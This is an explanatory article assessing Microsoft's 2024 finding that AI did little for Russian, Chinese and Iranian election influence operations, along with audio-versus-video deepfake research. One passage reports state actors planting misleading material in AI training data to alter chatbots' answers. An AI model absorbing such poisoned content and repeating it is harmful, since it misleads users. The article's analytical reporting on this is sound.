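# Microsoft's 2024 finding that AI did little for foreign influence operations

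## What did Microsoft's 2024 report say about AI and influence operations?

Microsoft released the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2024, the fifth edition of its yearly survey of cyber threats, on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the US presidential election. In a few pages on foreign propaganda, Microsoft judged that AI-generated content had so far had "a limited effect" on the influence operations of Russia, China and Iran, and that fake audio had shaped audiences' perceptions more than fake video. Many people had expected deepfakes to fool voters on a large scale in that year's elections.

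Most of the report deals with ransomware, stolen passwords and espionage. In a summary of the report's ten main points, Microsoft (2024) said it draws on more than 78 trillion security signals a day and watches over 1,500 groups. Such signals help to catch intruders in a network but are of little use for judging whether a fake recording changed anyone's mind. A separate team, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), tracks state influence operations. MTAC published a series of reports on the 2024 US election. The first, *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), named Russia, Iran and China as the states whose operations MTAC follows most closely.

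### Terms

An influence operation is a coordinated effort, here by a state or its proxies, to shift the attitudes or behaviour of a foreign audience. Most of the tools are old, such as state broadcasters, false personas on social media, websites that pose as local newspapers, and stolen documents leaked at a useful moment. MTAC borrows a distinction from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Election influence covers any open or secret effort by a foreign government to affect an election, including voters' preferences. Election interference is the part of that effort that targets the technical side, such as voter registration. A break-in at a voter registry therefore counts as both, while a forged video of a candidate is only influence. Microsoft's finding about AI concerns forged videos and similar content.

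A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Some deepfakes are fully synthetic, with AI generating all or nearly all of what the viewer sees and hears. AI-enhanced content adds an AI-made part to real or conventionally made material, such as a cloned voice over genuine footage. A cheap fake can be made without AI, using a misleading cut, a staged scene, a false caption or a copied news logo. These distinctions matter to the finding because MTAC thought AI-enhanced material worked better than fully synthetic video, so a conclusion about one may not apply to the other.

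For a fake to change an election, someone has to make it, people have to see it, some of them have to believe it, and some of the believers have to act differently, by switching their vote or staying home. Each step needs its own evidence. Finding the fake shows only that someone made it. Views and shares measure reach, but imperfectly. Microsoft noted in 2023 that where newly detected false personas had large followings, most of the followers were inauthentic. Belief is harder to measure, because people also share things they doubt or want to mock. A change in turnout or votes is harder still, because it requires an estimate of what the same voters would have done without the fake. Reach alone doesn't establish an effect, since a video can get millions of views without persuading anyone, and a phone call to a few hundred people could matter in a close local race.

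### What people feared before the 2024 elections

In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a speech in Washington that deepfakes were his biggest concern about AI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that he singled out foreign influence operations like those Russia, China and Iran were already running.

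By the end of that year, the warnings had grown stronger. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said in an article that Fortune (2023) ran in late December. He conceded that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. According to The Information (2024), he had in mind fabricated footage of President Joe Biden on the way to hospital, or of a run on the banks.

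The best-known forecast came from the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024. In September 2023, the Forum asked nearly 1,500 experts to rate the likely severity of various risks on a scale from 1 to 7. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first for the next two years, with an average of 4.7. In a separate question, 53% picked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, second to extreme weather at 66%. The Forum warned that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" within two years.

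That forecast is less specific than its reputation suggests. Its top-ranked category covered all false content, whether or not AI was involved, although the World Economic Forum (2024) attributed much of the growing concern to AI's capacity to flood information systems with false narratives. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", listed as a separate risk, ranked only 29th over the same two years. When the Forum asked business executives about threats to their own countries, misinformation ranked first in India, but sixth in the United States and eleventh in the United Kingdom. The experts ranked risks by how severe they might be, and none of these figures is the probability that a deepfake would decide a vote.

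MTAC's analysts were more restrained than Microsoft's president. In November 2023 Microsoft predicted that Russia-affiliated actors would probably use generative AI, which produces text, pictures and sound on request, and that their techniques would improve as the tools did. It did not predict that the results would deceive voters.

Technology companies responded to the alarm with a voluntary agreement against election deepfakes. Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and twelve more companies joined them, as PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of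 candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. Signatories promised to take "reasonable precautions" against the making of such content, try to detect it on their platforms, attach signals that identify content's origin where feasible, and tell the public what they were doing. The commitments ran through 2024 and did not cover research models or most models for business customers.

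In the accord, the companies acknowledged that traditional manipulations, which they called "cheapfakes", could serve the same purposes as deepfakes. They also accepted that no technical measure, or combination of measures, could fully remove the risk. Both points anticipate the later finding. Microsoft intended MTAC's monitoring to help meet its commitments under the accord. When Microsoft assessed the threat in October 2024, it was also selling generative AI and had promised to limit its misuse.

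### The April 2024 verdict

MTAC first reported that AI had done less than predicted in its second election report, *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election*, of 17 April 2024. Russia, China and Iran had all used generative AI in some form since the previous summer, and MTAC had kept a log of incidents. It compared this record with the hypothesis that polished, fully synthetic deepfake videos would deceive or confuse the public on a mass scale. Its findings so far suggested that the hypothesis "has not borne out".

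MTAC reported that state actors' AI content had rarely spread far on social media, and that it had seen such content genuinely deceive an audience "in only a few cases." Most of what people did share was simple forgery of a kind propagandists had used for a decade. False news stories carrying a real news outlet's logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video MTAC had assessed. This comparison is informative about reach, but it excludes AI-enhanced clips and cloned voices, which MTAC considered more dangerous.

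The analysts thought AI fakes could work under certain conditions. "Audiences do fall for generative AI content on occasion," the company wrote in the accompanying blog post, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* (2024). They thought a fake was more likely to work if its makers added a little AI to authentic material, or used audio instead of video. It also helped to reach people privately, by phone or direct message, and to release the fake during a crisis, before the facts were known. Fakes of unfamiliar people were harder to spot than fakes of famous ones, because American voters have watched hundreds of videos of their presidential candidates and may notice something odd, but few know how a local election worker looks or talks.

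MTAC also allowed that its verdict might not hold through November. Microsoft wrote that if a sophisticated deepfake did appear that month, the tool used to make it "has likely not yet entered the marketplace".

Of the earlier fears, Smith's worry about deepfakes in foreign influence operations is closest to what MTAC examined. Etzioni's warning of a tsunami was partly about volume, and that part could come true even if no single video fooled many people. The World Economic Forum had gone further and suggested that propagandists might not even need manipulated content, because raising the question of whether something was fabricated could be enough to serve their ends. Counting successful deepfake videos cannot show whether the Forum was right.

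### The wording of October 2024

Six months later, the Digital Defense Report said AI-generated content had so far had "a limited effect", but warned that AI might yet matter as one part of a creative, multifaceted operation. Microsoft's summary of the report likewise called the impact "limited so far" and AI's potential to significantly amplify such campaigns "evident". It added that states were using AI to raise both productivity and engagement. A propagandist who can produce the same posts with half the staff benefits from AI even if the posts are no more persuasive.

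The sentence on audio appears in the report's passage on Russia, the country that Microsoft most associated with AI audio, but it repeats a general claim that Microsoft had made six months earlier. In April, Microsoft wrote that "audio manipulations have consistently been more impactful on audience perceptions", and gave fake recordings from Slovakia's election campaign as an example. The sentence does not contradict the judgment of limited effect, because audio can have more effect than video even when both have little.

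The report includes a table that rates how much China, Russia, and Iran and its proxies use AI text, AI images, and AI audio or video. Each rating is low, medium or high, with examples. The ratings do not measure whether anyone believed the output. Microsoft's summary described China as the leader in AI-generated imagery aimed at elections, Russia as focused on audio manipulation, and Iran as a gradual adopter of AI. The table cannot support the claim that audio works better than video because it combines the two in one category.

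Microsoft made a stronger claim in the blog post that launched the report, *Escalating Cyber Threats Demand Stronger Global Defense and Cooperation* (2024). After describing Chinese imagery and Russian audio, the company stated that it had "not observed this content being effective in swaying audiences". This leaves almost no room for even minor success, so the report's phrase "limited effect" is safer to quote. The stronger claim fits badly with the few cases MTAC had reported in April of people being deceived, and with the claim that audio had shaped perceptions. The statements are compatible if "swaying" means changing political opinions, since people can be deceived without changing theirs, but Microsoft did not define the word. Even the stronger claim covers only what Microsoft observed, and an outside observer could easily miss a change of mind among people who heard a recording in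 a private chat.

The finding has a narrow scope. Unless the report notes otherwise, its data cover July 2023 to June 2024. That period includes Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024 but ends about four months before the American vote, and MTAC expected all three states to increase their activity in those months. The finding covers foreign states and their proxies, but not domestic activists, pranksters or candidates who made fakes of their opponents, so it does not assess the role of AI in the 2024 elections as a whole.

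Although Microsoft found that AI had had little effect, it still asked states to accept limits on their covert use of AI in influence operations. In its summary, it called for international norms on such use, along with investment in detection systems and digital literacy. Microsoft doubted that norms alone would be enough, writing in the launch post that states face no meaningful consequence for breaking the existing norms for conduct in cyberspace, and that attacks by states had kept growing in volume and aggression.

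## What evidence did Microsoft have, and did its later reports agree?

Microsoft based its finding on a log of incidents going back to about July 2023. MTAC's analysts and three other Microsoft teams collected cases across what Microsoft called "a spectrum of manipulation types", and looked at how far the material spread and whether it seemed to fool audiences.

Clint Watts, a former Army officer and FBI agent who ran MTAC, told a cybersecurity conference in September 2024 that his team had logged "hundreds of instances" over 14 months, according to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*. He said the team tried to track every time a state used AI "in some form" for its online activity. That would include a machine-translated post as well as a forged video of a president, so the figure is not a count of deepfakes.

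Microsoft used this log for its April comparison, in which news stories with forged logos drew more views than any fully synthetic video. It also drew on the log when it observed that most of what people shared was simple forgery. That observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because there may just have been more forgeries to share. If a propagandist releases 900 simple forgeries and 100 AI fakes, and one in fifty of each kind takes off, 18 forgeries and 2 AI fakes will spread. The successes will include nine times as many forgeries, although neither method works better than the other. MTAC itself expected AI content to be a small part of what foreign states released before the US vote, so this problem applies here. The April comparison is less affected, since the forged stories beat even the most-watched synthetic video. But a small group of synthetic videos also has fewer chances to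 produce a hit, and Microsoft did not publish how many items of each kind it had compared.

### China

The Chinese network that Microsoft calls Taizi Flood, and links to China's Ministry of Public Security, made the heaviest use of AI images. It posted them during the Maui wildfires of August 2023 as part of a coordinated disinformation campaign, and later in posts about protests on American campuses. By Microsoft's count, the network operated across 175 websites and 58 languages, but those figures measure its output and give little indication of its audience. Two posts from accounts posing as American voters, which Microsoft reproduced in April 2024, had about 3,000 views each.

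AI may not have been the reason for the poor results, since Taizi Flood also did badly in a campaign in which Microsoft mentioned no AI. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024*, an update that MTAC issued on 23 October, described the network's campaign against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. The accounts tagged politicians, celebrities and news outlets to get attention, but received "virtually no authentic engagement". Posts attacking Barry Moore, an Alabama congressman, often in antisemitic language, did get a response from real users. Watts thought the network's difficulty was cultural. He told the September conference that Chinese operators "always struggle with cultural context" because fewer of them have spent time abroad than their Russian counterparts, and that they had more AI tools with which to try to make up for it.

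### Russia

Russia offers a better test because its operators had already reached Americans. Storm-1679, one of the Russia-linked video producers, made films under the title "Olympics Has Fallen" with cloned voices of Tom Cruise and Elon Musk. The fake Cruise voice narrated a mock documentary attacking the Paris Olympics over the exclusion of Russian athletes. AI supplied the narrator, but much of the rest was ordinary propaganda film-making. In Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), MTAC judged that Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI "to little effect".

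Storm-1516, the other producer, relied on actors. It staged a video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and major news outlets covered it. Microsoft described the group's usual method in April. Someone posing as a whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation in a video on a channel created for the purpose. A network of websites that seem unconnected to the channel then reports the accusation as news. After days or weeks, Americans repeat the story, probably without knowing where it started.

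Over the summer, Russian actors appeared to decide that simpler methods worked better. In August, Microsoft said that nearly all the actors it followed had tried to include AI content, but that many had since gone back to simple edits, misdescribing footage and putting trusted logos on false information. It had found one Russian and one Chinese actor using generative AI in that period, both with "limited to no impact". In September, Watts said that all the Russian actors had tried deepfakes and had "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations".

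The propagandists' move away from AI tools is some of the best evidence Microsoft had, because they have their own view of what their work achieves and no reason to abandon a tool that serves them well. It is not conclusive, since they may have been watching the same view counts as MTAC. They may also have given up on the tools available that year and not on using AI altogether. Watts said of AI video that "the technology is mostly not quite there", and that faces and gestures often looked inhuman. That reason for avoiding AI would no longer apply once the tools improved.

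MTAC's October update contains its clearest pair of cases, both aimed at Vice President Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president:

| | Harris deepfake | Hit-and-run video |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Russian influence actors | Storm-1516 |
| Content | Harris appears to say Trump could not "even die with dignity" | A false claim that Harris was involved in a hit-and-run |
| Method | AI-generated voice in a video | Staged scene |
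| Reach | Tens of thousands of views on X | Millions of impressions across social media |

Microsoft concluded from the second case that traditional techniques had had "much more impact and reach" than AI content. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts views on a single platform and the other counts impressions on several, but that probably doesn't account for a gap of roughly a hundredfold. A more serious problem is that the videos were also distributed differently. Russian-language accounts posted the deepfake first, and it gained its views after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared it. Storm-1516 had a practised system of websites and amplifiers. Storm-1679's experience suggests how much distribution matters. When it moved its fake news clips from Russian-language Telegram channels to X in September 2024, they drew more engagement, even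 though they still used the same basic trick of imitating Fox News, the FBI or *Wired*.

The quality of the staged videos does not explain their success. In late September, Storm-1516 released a video in which a man posing as a park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. MTAC called it clearly scripted and unconvincing. It thought the group's strength was building a superficial trail of evidence behind a sensational story. An AI video sent through the same system might have done as well or better, and the comparison with the Harris deepfake cannot rule that out.

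In April, MTAC had listed five conditions under which it thought a fake was more likely to work. The Harris deepfake and the Olympic films both used a cloned voice, which met one of the conditions, but both did poorly. MTAC could explain this consistently with its list, because the people imitated were famous and the setting was public. But with five conditions to choose from, it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. It would have been a firmer test if the analysts had predicted which fakes would spread before seeing the numbers.

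One case could have contradicted the October finding. On 16 October 2024, the day after the Digital Defense Report came out, a video appeared on X in which a man accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexually assaulting him at a Minnesota high school. It got nearly 5 million views in under 24 hours. MTAC attributed it to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence and said it showed signs of manipulation. Fact-checkers also called it manipulated, but other researchers were unsure how it had been manipulated, or how much. If AI had generated the man's face or voice, the video would be a state-linked AI fake that reached about as many people as the group's staged videos. MTAC left the question open and did not treat the video as an exception to its finding.

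### Iran

Iranian groups used AI to save labour. In one operation, hackers broke into streaming television channels and broadcast a false news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The channels already had viewers, so the size of the audience owed more to the break-in than to the presenter. In another, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2035 ran websites posing as local American news outlets and used AI to reword articles stolen from real publications. Some sites targeted Democrats and others targeted Republicans. Microsoft reported in October that each site was publishing about eight articles a week, but gave no readership figures.

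Iran's most consequential operation of the campaign depended on authentic documents, which AI could not supply. Hackers stole non-public material from Trump's campaign and sent it to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign and to American news organisations. The US Justice Department indicted three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guard over the theft in September 2024. Iranian hackers had used a similar combination of theft and deception in 2020, when they sent emails in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, ordering Florida residents to vote for Trump "or else". The AI newsreader and the reworded articles were easy additions to methods that Iran already had.

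### How far can the evidence be trusted?

Outsiders cannot check the log because Microsoft has released neither the list of cases nor the rule its analysts used to decide that an audience had been deceived. "Several times more views" could also reflect a few very popular forgeries. In the company's defence, publishing a complete list would let Russia, China and Iran see which of their operations Microsoft had noticed, and it described enough individual cases for others to examine some of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed Microsoft's finding that Storm-1516 had staged the hit-and-run video, and said that Russia was using both AI and traditional techniques, but neither statement confirms the comparison of reach.

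Views are also a poor measure of persuasion. Microsoft's best answer is that it was testing a claim about mass deception, and a video that few people see cannot deceive a nation. Low reach is good evidence against that claim, though not against a small local effect. Watts could cite millions of impressions when he said that Russia's "greatest hits" still worked, but MTAC had not shown that the hit-and-run video changed any votes. The evidence supports the narrower claim that conventional fakes spread further than AI ones.

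Microsoft could study only the fakes that were detected, and these are likely to include too many poorly made ones, because those are easier to detect. But Microsoft monitors many operations. It says it tracks 200 influence operations groups, and in April 2024 it knew of at least 70 sets of Russia-affiliated activity pushing messages about Ukraine. A forgery that millions of people saw would also have attracted journalists and fact-checkers, so MTAC is unlikely to have missed a fake on the scale people had feared.

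It is far more likely to have missed small ones. The Washington Times (2024) reported Watts's view that crowds on social media are good at spotting deepfakes, and that people tend to be duped "when they're alone". An outside analyst sees little of what people receive in private. Watts also called the production of more content in foreign languages the "most overlooked and valuable" use of language models, but a well-translated post carries no obvious sign of its origin, so the log probably undercounts this use.

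Microsoft's business is a further reason for caution, because the company sells both generative AI and protection against people who misuse it. In February 2024, Microsoft reported that hackers working for foreign states had begun to use AI. Bajak (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, responded by asking why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". McGraw was talking about cyberattacks, but the same conflict of interest applies to propaganda.

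As a seller of AI, Microsoft gains if the public thinks deepfakes do little harm, but as a seller of security, it gains if customers are frightened. In 2023 its president called deepfakes his biggest concern about AI, and its analysts later reported that the worst had not happened, which makes it harder to read the finding as marketing. Checking the finding still requires evidence from people with nothing to sell, such as the counts of election deepfakes that independent researchers made after the votes.

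### More use in 2025, but more effect?

In its next Digital Defense Report, published in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI in influence operations had "picked up aggressively" over the previous six months. On its web page, MTAC dates the surge to the first half of 2025. The increase therefore came after the 2024 American election and does not overturn what Microsoft had said about that campaign.

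News organisations reported different figures for the size of the increase, which they took from a chart in the report. The Associated Press (2025) wrote that Microsoft had identified more than 200 instances in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024 and more than ten times the number in 2023. Zhou (2025), in *The Epoch Times*, wrote that the number had grown more than fourfold since July 2024. Both can be right, but they imply different limits for July 2024. The chart's scale stops at 250, so the first account implies fewer than 125 instances that month and the second no more than about 60. These are probably monthly figures rather than a running total, because Watts had already spoken of hundreds of cases by September 2024.

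Even the higher growth rate would not show that AI had become more persuasive. The chart shows the number of AI content samples that Microsoft had assessed, by posting date. That number rises if states make more AI content, but also if analysts search harder or get better at recognising it. One campaign can add dozens of samples. Microsoft warned of "AI-first actors", groups that put AI-made content ahead of traditional methods. It said they had moved "from spectacle to saturation", flooding the internet with synthetic media to numb audiences and exhaust detection systems. Such a campaign could raise the count steeply even if almost nobody saw each item.

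Some of the other new tactics would not show up in view counts. Microsoft reported digital copies of trusted news presenters, which it called "AI twinning", cloned voices used in ways that avoid breaking the law, and attempts to plant misleading material in the data from which AI models learn. The last tactic aims to change chatbots' future answers, so a web page written for that purpose could succeed even if no person read it. MTAC's 2024 comparison of how many people saw different fakes would miss it.

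Microsoft claimed that AI, combined with conventional hacking techniques, had made influence operations "more effective", easier to scale and harder to trace. It also explained for the first time how it rates impact. Analysts consider an item's potential stakes, its reach, and its persistence across platforms and audiences, and Microsoft plotted average scores for China, Iran and Russia on a scale from 0 to 10. This improves on the unexplained judgments of 2024. Persistence is especially useful to measure, because a false story that keeps returning for months may do more harm than one that peaks in a day. But stakes concern what could happen, and reach and persistence describe circulation, so an item could score highly on all three without changing anyone's mind. A higher average would therefore not show that a country's operations had persuaded anyone.

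The two reports conflict less than their tone suggests. In 2024 Microsoft had called the effect limited "so far" and expected AI's role to grow, and an operation can become more effective and still achieve little. But the argument from the actors' behaviour weakened between the two reports. In September 2024 Watts could say that the Russians had tried deepfakes and gone back to older tricks, but by mid-2025 Microsoft was describing actors for whom AI was the core of the strategy. If states give up tools that don't work, their return to AI is a sign that it had become more useful to them, though it may only have become cheaper.

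The latest edition, published on 1 October 2026 and covering July 2025 to June 2026, gives the subject less prominence. None of the ten main takeaways in Microsoft (2026) is about state influence operations. The emphasis has moved to stolen identities, attacks on AI systems and the speed of cyberattacks. This does not mean that Microsoft has withdrawn either of its earlier judgments, because the report still has a chapter on nation-state and geopolitical threats.

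In one of the ten takeaways, Microsoft warns that as real and synthetic content become harder to tell apart, people can become easier to manipulate and less confident in legitimate sources. The World Economic Forum had raised a similar possibility before the 2024 elections. This kind of harm can occur without a successful deepfake, and neither MTAC's log nor its later impact score was designed to detect it.

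## Does fake audio deceive people better than fake video?

Microsoft's claim that fake audio has more effect than fake video was plausible in 2024, but its examples do not establish it. An experiment from that period found people were less likely to suspect a fake voice on its own than a fake video with sound. Video generators have improved since then, and in recent tests viewers spotted fake videos about as often as listeners spotted cloned voices.

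### Microsoft's reasons

In April 2024 Microsoft argued that suitable recordings for cloning a voice exist for more people than suitable footage for faking a video, and that a believable fake voice takes less money and computing power to make. It also thought fake audio was harder to debunk, because listeners lack the contextual clues that a picture can provide. Only this last reason explains why a listener might believe fake audio, since low cost explains only why a propagandist might make more of it.

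MTAC listed five conditions for a successful fake: using audio, mixing AI with authentic material, reaching people in private, appearing during a crisis and imitating someone little known. Microsoft observed that fully synthetic videos of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had become routine, and that people often debunked them quickly because nearly everything in them was fabricated. Material that mixed real and AI-generated content was more convincing and cheaper to make. Fakes work better in private because someone on the phone has nobody to ask. Microsoft said that, as with little-known people, audiences are also easier to fool with languages and regions they do not understand well.

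Microsoft attributed much of AI audio's greater impact to where people hear it, such as in a phone call or a direct message. If so, a fake video in a private message might work just as well, and a fake recording posted in public would lose much of its advantage. In September 2024 The Washington Times quoted MTAC's head, Clint Watts, as calling audio "easier to create and more impactful", provided that its makers did it well and released it at the right moment. Testing whether sound itself matters would require fakes that are alike in nearly everything but medium, and the best-known cases differ in almost every way.

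### The Slovak recording

Microsoft's example came from Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election (Microsoft called it presidential), a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. Savoia writes in *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger* that the supposed plan included buying votes from the country's Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová both quickly denied the recording was genuine.

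The fake recording from the Slovak election was an odd example of convincing audio. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, found that it circulated as a video showing a still picture of the two speakers. The sound was so poor that the makers had added subtitles, and she thought it did not seem authentic even on first hearing. Some viewers may have relied more on the subtitles than on the sound.

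Kőváry Sólymos, a reporter at the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, traced how the clip spread. Shortly after noon, when the file was about two hours old, Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it from a private Telegram account to his own channel, where it received about 13,000 views. At around three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts received about 50,000 more. The police published a warning about AI fakes within an hour, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had debunked the clip by ten that evening. An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. Savoia wrote that "millions" had heard this clip and a separate fake about beer prices, far more than any of these counts. But the clip also spread by chain email, and nobody could count those copies.

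Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election. His party finished about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, ahead of Šimečka's. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said a digitally altered video had swung the result. If the fake worked only by moving voters from Šimečka to Fico, it would have had to move about 75,000 people to account for the whole margin. That is an implausibly large share of the known audience, many of whom followed pro-Russian politicians and were unlikely to vote for Šimečka anyway.

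Šimečka led in the exit polls and then lost, but that gap cannot be a sign of the fake recording's influence, though it was part of the case that the recording decided the election. An exit poll asks people how they have just voted, so it would already have included anyone the recording had persuaded two days earlier. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, attribute the gap at least partly to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters.

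De Nadal and Jančárik also report that only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and that more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. A recording about a rigged election would have confirmed what these people already thought. They do not conclude that the recording was harmless, however. Prominent politicians passed it on, private messaging hid some of its reach, and it came out during Slovakia's pre-election silence period, when the media may not discuss election-related developments.

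*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording played a key role by bringing disenchanted voters to the polls. This is more plausible than many voters switching parties, because a fake can make people angry enough to vote without changing which party they prefer. But the paper acknowledges that its analysis is speculative because data is lacking. The dispute remains unsettled, and the evidence does not show that a deepfake decided the election.

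The Slovak clip may not have been a foreign operation either, and Microsoft called its attribution unclear. On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia. A Slovak interior ministry official saw similarities between that statement and the clip but said he could not prove a connection.

### Three other fakes

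A cloned voice released on election day can fail, as a case from Taiwan shows. On 13 January 2024, the day of the presidential election, the Chinese network Taizi Flood posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the billionaire owner of Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had left the race in November and had endorsed nobody. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) says that YouTube acted before the clips reached many users. The audience also had some warning, because fact-checkers had already exposed a forged letter with the same endorsement that had circulated days earlier. Microsoft discussed the recordings under a heading that said AI "fails to sway", and found that no single formula had consistently won engagement for Chinese campaigns. Less than two weeks later, it wrote that audio had "consistently" been more impactful than video.

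In February 2024, a doctored clip from the French news channel France24 used a clone of a presenter's voice to report that President Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Ukraine for fear of assassination. Like the Storm-1679 films with cloned celebrity voices, it was a video with AI audio. Viewers also saw real footage of the presenter, so the clip is better evidence for the effectiveness of mixing AI with authentic footage than of fake audio alone.

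The fake that best fits Microsoft's account was domestic, so it falls outside the company's finding on foreign states. In January 2024, Democratic voters in New Hampshire received phone calls from a clone of President Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the coming primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, put the number of recipients in the tens of thousands. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and a magician made the 40-second recording for $150 with a voice-cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls received a $1 million fine. Prosecutors charged Kramer with two dozen crimes, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

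Neither the fines nor the acquittal shows how voters reacted, and nobody appears to have measured whether the calls lowered turnout. The calls reached people privately, shortly before a vote, but they imitated one of the most familiar voices in the country. If they deceived many listeners, delivery by phone may have mattered more than the quality of the voice clone.

In all four cases, the fakes had advantages besides the use of sound. The Slovak clip posed as a leaked private conversation and came out just before a vote, when the media could not discuss it. The France24 clip had genuine pictures, and the robocall had no crowd to correct it. The Gou recordings had good timing but appeared in public after a related forgery had failed. The cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of sound, and nobody released a matching video for comparison.

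### Can people spot a fake voice?

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 2,215 recruited participants, that kept the message constant and changed only the medium. In the first, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches by Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, were real. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video without subtitles, 81% with audio alone, and about 86% with both picture and sound. Guessing would have produced 50%. Fake audio was thus slightly harder to catch than fake video with sound, as Microsoft's argument predicts, but considerably easier to catch than silent video.

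AI voices made the fakes harder to spot. In the second experiment, people recognised 83% of the fake presidential videos voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those voiced by a text-to-speech program. The third experiment used only AI voices for its fakes. Compared with a transcript, sound alone raised accuracy on fabricated speeches by about 15 percentage points, while video with sound raised it by 27.

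These participants all knew that they were looking for fakes, which people on social media usually are not. In the fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues therefore simply asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. People voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fake videos with sound, but only 13.0% of the fake audio clips. They also suspected 8.6% of the genuine audio clips, so without a prompt they barely distinguished fake voices from real ones. This is the best experimental support for Microsoft's claim, but the sample was small and the video-editing tools were those current in 2023.

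The fourth experiment complicates the claim. The researchers had an actor re-voice 16 genuine speeches. People recognised the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% when they also saw the real footage. This suggests that a fake voice may be more convincing with video than without it. The study used an actor and not an AI clone, but the result fits Microsoft's view that a little fakery works best when added to authentic material.

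Research that pools many studies also does not show that fake audio deceives people better than fake video. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. People identified deepfakes correctly 55.5% of the time overall and did best on audio, at 62%, which is the reverse of what Microsoft's claim would suggest. The comparison is loose because the studies of each medium used different fakes, of varying quality, and many of the voices came from older programs.

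Voice clones have improved considerably. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found in *Warning* that 529 listeners spotted speech deepfakes 73% of the time. Barrington and colleagues later cloned the voices of 220 ordinary people with the service used for the Biden robocall, and 300 listeners recognised the clones as fake about 61% of the time. In a separate test, 304 people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, they said yes about 80% of the time. Nobody had told them that some of the voices might be artificial, which makes this test closer to answering a phone call. Most of the clips lasted only seconds, however, and listeners were better at recognising clones in longer ones.

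Müller and Choong ran the largest listening study, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about voices from 138 systems. Compared with a similar game in 2021, accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people are no worse at detecting fakes but have become more suspicious of real speech. However, suspicion alone should have raised accuracy on fakes, which instead fell slightly, so players had probably also become worse at telling fake speech from real. The players were volunteers and the two games used different fakes, so the trend is uncertain.

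Practice helps only a little. Players got immediate feedback but improved only from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that skill at spotting AI faces does not carry over to voices.

### Has better video closed the gap?

Microsoft's argument that fake audio deceives better because it lacks visual clues depends on fake video having visible flaws. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell real video from fake. In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. The paper also cites earlier work in which people were right on only 43% of videos that AI had generated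 from a text description. That is worse than guessing, and is hard to reconcile with MTAC's view that fully synthetic video is unconvincing.

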